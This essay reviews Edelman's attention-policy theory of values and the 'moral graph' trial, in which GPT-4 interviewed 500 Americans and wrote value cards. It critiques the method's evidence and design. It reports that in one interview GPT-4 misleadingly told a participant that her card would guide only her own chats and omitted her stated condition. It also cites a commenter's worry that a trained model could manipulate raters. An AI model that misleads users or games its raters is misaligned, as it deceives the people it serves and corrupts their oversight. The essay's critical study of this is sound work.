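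"Be honest" is too vague to be an attention policy. Edelman gives two policies that people might call honesty. One person attends to what she feels about each subject and lets it show. Another attends to false impressions her listener might form and tries to prevent them. If both were nurses giving a patient test results, the first might let her concern show, while the second would check that the patient hadn't taken "negative" to mean bad news.

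*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) divides honesty into three values, each with its own list of things to notice. The table gives some of them.

| Value | What the person attends to |
|---|---|
| Epistemic humility | Doubts that come from the limits of her methods; the difference between fact and speculation |
| Honest exchange | Phrasings that convey what she means; openings for the other person to share what they know |
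| Embodied authenticity | Bodily sensations that show whether she fully endorses her words; chances to speak from the heart, even at some risk |

Edelman doesn't count every attention policy as a value. A driver watches the road because she doesn't want to crash. An employee chooses his words carefully because his boss fires people who speak imprecisely. Both have judged that a policy is useful for getting or avoiding something, which Edelman calls an instrumental judgement. Someone else might open up to a friend about a struggle, find that it brings them closer, and decide to be more honest with her friends. If she concludes that honesty is part of what makes a friendship good, she has made a constitutive judgement. She treats the benefits she noticed as evidence for this conclusion, not as the purpose of being honest.

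An interviewer can tell the two kinds of judgement apart by asking:

- Do her reasons all point to one outcome, or are they varied and loosely connected?
- Would she drop the policy if she could get the same benefits without it?
- Would she let a clone or a machine carry it out for her?
- While following it, does she keep checking whether it is working?

Most drivers would let a perfectly safe car watch the road, but few people would send a clone to be honest with their friends. Edelman reports that the answers almost always agree. He bases this only on his own experience, and the draft's appendix for a sample interview is still blank.

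### Choices that count and choices that don't

Edelman wants to use these policies to improve on revealed preference, the practice of inferring what benefits people from what they choose. He grants that revealed preference applies to every part of life, reflects the tradeoffs people make, and doesn't require them to be articulate. But a company can get people to choose its product without serving their interests, for instance by misinforming them or by making its social media accounts necessary for finding a job. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (2026) adds that people may adapt their preferences to constrained circumstances.

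His alternative, which he calls Meaningful Choice, is a preference relation that uses only some of a person's choices. Option A ranks above option B if she chose A when she could have had B, and the attention policies that led her to A were mainly constitutive rather than instrumental.

In Edelman's example, Janet takes a soul-crushing job. She says it is the only way to feed her children, but also that she believes in taking responsibility for her family. An interviewer would first check that taking responsibility is a constitutive policy for her, then ask what else she considered. Edelman expects her to have found a wide variety of options if she was looking for ways to take responsibility, and a narrower range if she was looking for any job that would feed her family. In the second case, her choice would reflect her situation more than her values.

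This would stop an employer from claiming that workers prefer its jobs when they have no alternative. But Janet may have considered few options because few existed, no matter how strongly responsibility guided her search. Ignoring her choice also discards the fact, relevant to her welfare, that she puts feeding her children above having bearable work. And if many choices don't count, many pairs of options remain unranked, so the relation will usually be incomplete, unlike the preferences a utility function represents.

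Edelman suggests asking people in Janet's position whether they wish they had faced a different choice, though he isn't sure how to include their answers in a calculation. He also concedes that his method requires more introspection than revealed preference and is much harder to verify. The method may also be subject to the problem of adaptation, because someone who has had to make do for years may come to see making do as part of living well.

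### From an interview to a moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 conduct the interviews. They define a value as a set of constitutive attention policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice. They wanted to produce a description of people's values that developers could train a language model to follow.

Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT and said what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the second, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer. In the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. If participants replied with a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 might ask what good thing the rule protects, when they had lived by it, or what a person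 they admire would pay attention to.

The program then wrote a value card, with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. Before showing the card, it checked whether an earlier participant's card expressed the same value. If so, it showed the participant that card instead and asked how well it fitted.

Next, GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from the value on one card to the value on another. In one story, a parent who wanted to inspire discipline realises that the real aim was a sense of achievement, and that curiosity is a more powerful way to reach it. Each participant read three such stories and said whether the person had become wiser. If most of those who judged a pair of values said yes, the program drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. Each arrow applies to a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. The cards and arrows form the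 moral graph.

To find the "wisest" values, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links between them. In its usual form,

score = 0.15 + 0.85 × sum of (score of each card with an arrow to this one ÷ number of arrows leaving that card)

Suppose three cards that nobody considers wiser than any other card each have an arrow to card A, and A has an arrow to card D. The three cards score 0.15 each. A scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.45, or about 0.53, and D scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.53, or about 0.60. D ranks above A even though it has one incoming arrow and A has three, because D inherits most of A's score.

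PageRank lets a value rise if people consider it wiser than a popular one, but it also gives a single arrow near the top a large effect on the ranking. With 500 participants and three stories each, there were at most 1,500 judgements for the graph's 100 arrows, or about 15 per arrow. PageRank also assumes that if D is wiser than A and A is wiser than B, then D is wiser than B. Klingefjord and colleagues say this seems to hold for at least one step but needs more research.

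### What 500 Americans thought of it

The participants were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation, and typically took 15 minutes. Of these participants, 97 per cent ended up with a card, and 85 values remained after the program merged duplicates.

| Participants who | Share |
|---|---|
| Felt well represented by the process | 89.1% |
| Thought their value had a fair position in the graph | 89% |
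| Gained respect for the other participants | 75.2% |
| Learned something about other people's values | 70.3% |

Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two comparison studies, each with 300 people, on Pol.is, a platform where participants write short statements and vote on them. The interviews scored higher on every question they compared, but this may simply be because people like being asked about their lives for several minutes. A better comparison would give everyone an equally long interview and vary only what the program wrote at the end.

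In *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the trial, Edelman and Klingefjord (2023) warn that participants judged only the process, since no one had used a model trained on the graph. They expect satisfaction to fall once a graph has consequences that some people dislike. The 2024 paper is less careful in an appendix, where it presents the 89 per cent as participants who endorsed the winning value over their own. Participants were asked whether their own value had ended up in a fair position, and a person can accept that her value lost fairly without agreeing with the one that won.

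Another result was meant to show that the cards apply beyond the question that prompted them. When participants selected values that would be wise for their chosen question, they picked 38.2 per cent of the cards written for that question and 38.3 per cent of those written for the other two. But the program had selected the cards it showed partly for their similarity to the participant's own, which had already removed many of the poor fits. The figures would also be nearly equal if the cards were too general to suit one question better than another.

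Klingefjord and colleagues also report that the graph brought out expertise. In 60 interviews, the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in those interviews, "informed autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, though it slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This is encouraging, but it is one value, and it appeared in only 22 per cent of those interviews.

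### How much the interviewer adds

One published interview shows how a card can differ from what a person said. A participant opposed the abortion in the first scenario because she considered it murder. When GPT-4 asked about her own decisions, she described a time in college when she thought she was pregnant. She said she had been scared and worried, that she now considers how others would feel, and that the Bible guides her.

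Her card, "Religious Adherence", was about helping users adhere to their religious beliefs. It listed feelings of loyalty and blessing, which she hadn't mentioned, and left out the feelings of others, which she had mentioned. GPT-4 may have added the feelings of loyalty and blessing, or the program may have matched her to someone else's card.

She accepted the card only for Christians, because she believed that encouraging people to follow other religions would violate her own. GPT-4 assured her that the card would guide ChatGPT's conversations with her specifically. This was misleading, because the trial's purpose was to combine everyone's values into guidance for a model that many people would use. She objected again, then agreed "but only with fellow Christians", and the program submitted the card. The card shown in the transcript does not include her condition.

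*Our Tech*, the institute's description of its technology, claims that the interviewer double-checks that it isn't planting values in people's minds. In this interview, the checking was closer to persuasion. Two other experiments also give reason to worry about chatbots' influence. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), people judged whether to sacrifice one life to save five, and the advice swayed them even without an argument. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people rated immoral acts and discussed them with chatbots, with a follow-up about two weeks later. Neither study used the card interview, which consists mostly of questions, but their results make it unsafe to assume that a chatbot records values neutrally.

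A participant's approval of her card doesn't show that it records values she already held, because she would also approve it if the interviewer had changed her mind. One way to check would be to interview the same person twice, some weeks apart, with different language models or different questions, and see whether the cards match. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) used a similar design for simpler answers, presenting people with some of the same choices between kidney patients in up to ten sessions. In *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, a discussion of the 2024 paper on these interviews, a commenter asked whether the researchers had data on what happens when they vary the process, which is the most useful thing they could find out next.

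### Does everyone mean the same by "wiser"?

By Klingefjord and colleagues' definition, a person considers one value wiser than another in a context if, once she has learned to choose by the first, she no longer needs the second. The new value might clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it with other concerns.

Participants, however, only answered whether the person in the story had become wiser. A mother who thinks children need both discipline and curiosity might say yes because the parent in the story has learned something, even though she should say no under the special definition. Others might say yes because they like the new value more. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that their wording does not guarantee the intended meaning. They could check how participants understood the question by also asking which value they prefer and whether the person in the story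 still needs the old one. If participants' answers about wisdom always matched their preferences, the graph would only record which values are popular.

The stories are a further problem, because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Edelman and Klingefjord report that, of 71 possible arrows with enough votes, they removed only two because people disagreed about the direction. Some of this apparent agreement between Republicans and Democrats may be due to how well the stories were told. Klingefjord and colleagues say they don't yet know how far a convincing story can sway people. Showing people equally persuasive stories in both directions for every pair of values would help to find out.

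### Predicting what people do next

If a card records how someone really chooses, it should help predict her later choices. The trial didn't test this, and doing so would have been hard with these cards because participants described what a chatbot should attend to when advising a stranger, which may differ from what they attend to in their own lives.

*Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) offers a design that researchers could adapt to test value cards. Participants played a role-playing game about privacy, and a language model used records of their play to predict how they would answer ten yes-or-no questions a few days later. The researchers also compared models given different amounts of background material. For value cards, the comparison should include the participant's opening statement and her scores on one of Schwartz's questionnaires. If a model predicted her choices just as well from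 an opening statement such as "abortion is murder" as from the finished card, the interview would have added little. The test should also use real choices, because a person can answer a questionnaire in keeping with her card and then act differently.

### A short list or thousands of values

Edelman has also argued that no short list of universal human values can be complete. He thinks such lists tend to use vague words and leave out the many specific values that only small groups of people have discovered. Schwartz's ten values look like a counterexample, since researchers have largely reproduced their circular arrangement in samples from dozens of countries.

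Much of this disagreement is about the level of detail. Schwartz's values are broad goals, while Edelman's are ways of noticing things in a particular kind of situation. Schwartz suggested that the circle is like a continuum of colours. If so, ten broad goals could cover most of what motivates people, even if each contained countless attention policies. The 85 cards from only three questions fit this picture, but that number depends on how strictly duplicates were merged.

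Researchers could test the idea by asking people to rate how often each card guides their choices and to complete a Schwartz questionnaire. Schwartz places honesty within benevolence, where "honest exchange" would probably fall, but "embodied authenticity" sounds closer to self-direction. If most cards fell into recognisable regions of Schwartz's circle, both men would be right, and the cards would explain why a single score for honesty predicts behaviour poorly. If many cards fitted nowhere, that would be evidence that Schwartz's list is incomplete.

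The level of detail doesn't explain every difference. Edelman's sense of "values" excludes political causes and the standards a person presses on others. The participant who wanted only Christians to receive religious encouragement was expressing something of this kind, and it mattered a great deal to her. Some of the agreement in the moral graph may therefore arise because the format leaves out what people disagree about most.

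### Thick models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) describe attention policies as one kind of "thick model of value". A thick model specifies what a value is and how values relate to one another, but not which values people should hold. Edelman and colleagues compare it to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without dictating what anyone says. They want such models to distinguish values from impulses, addictions and social pressure, to represent shared values and norms, and to help people and programs apply values in new situations.

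They contrast thick models with two common alternatives. The first is preference rankings, and their objection is much like Sotala's. A ranking doesn't show whether a person chose a career out of ambition or under pressure from her family. Economists can exclude some choices, such as those made under addiction, but they need some idea of what is good for people to decide which ones to exclude. The second is plain text, such as an instruction that an AI system should be helpful. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction doesn't settle whether helping means giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind them.

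The objection to plain text also partly applies to value cards, which are lists of phrases that a language model has to interpret. "Moments when the user's eyes light up with interest" is more specific than "curiosity", but a chatbot can't see the user's eyes. The commenter on the 2024 paper argued that the format mainly determines how much people spell out and how much they leave to the model's common sense. The commenter also rejected the idea that cards prevent a model from pursuing a value to excess. A model trained hard enough to produce text that people rate highly on a card could still learn to manipulate the raters.

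A thick model's grammar can also rule out things that people care about. Edelman and colleagues give "acquiring wealth" as an example of something to exclude, because it is a means to other ends. Schwartz includes wealth within power, and power predicted votes for economically right-wing parties in Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen's study. A program that removed wealth from people's answers might describe their ideals more faithfully, but it would probably predict their votes less accurately.

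Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. In 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues were training a model on a larger moral graph, and Klingefjord, in *Wise AI*, describes a completed $5,550 grant for related work on an open model. Yet the 2025 paper lists as an open question whether values recorded as attention policies can reliably guide an AI system in ways that users would endorse. A forum post about it, *Full-Stack Alignment Paper / Idea from Edelman, Lowe et al*, expresses doubt that the work will do much for AI alignment but describes the moral graph as an interesting way for groups to reach agreement. The trial with 500 Americans offers more support for that use, since most participants came away respecting one another more.
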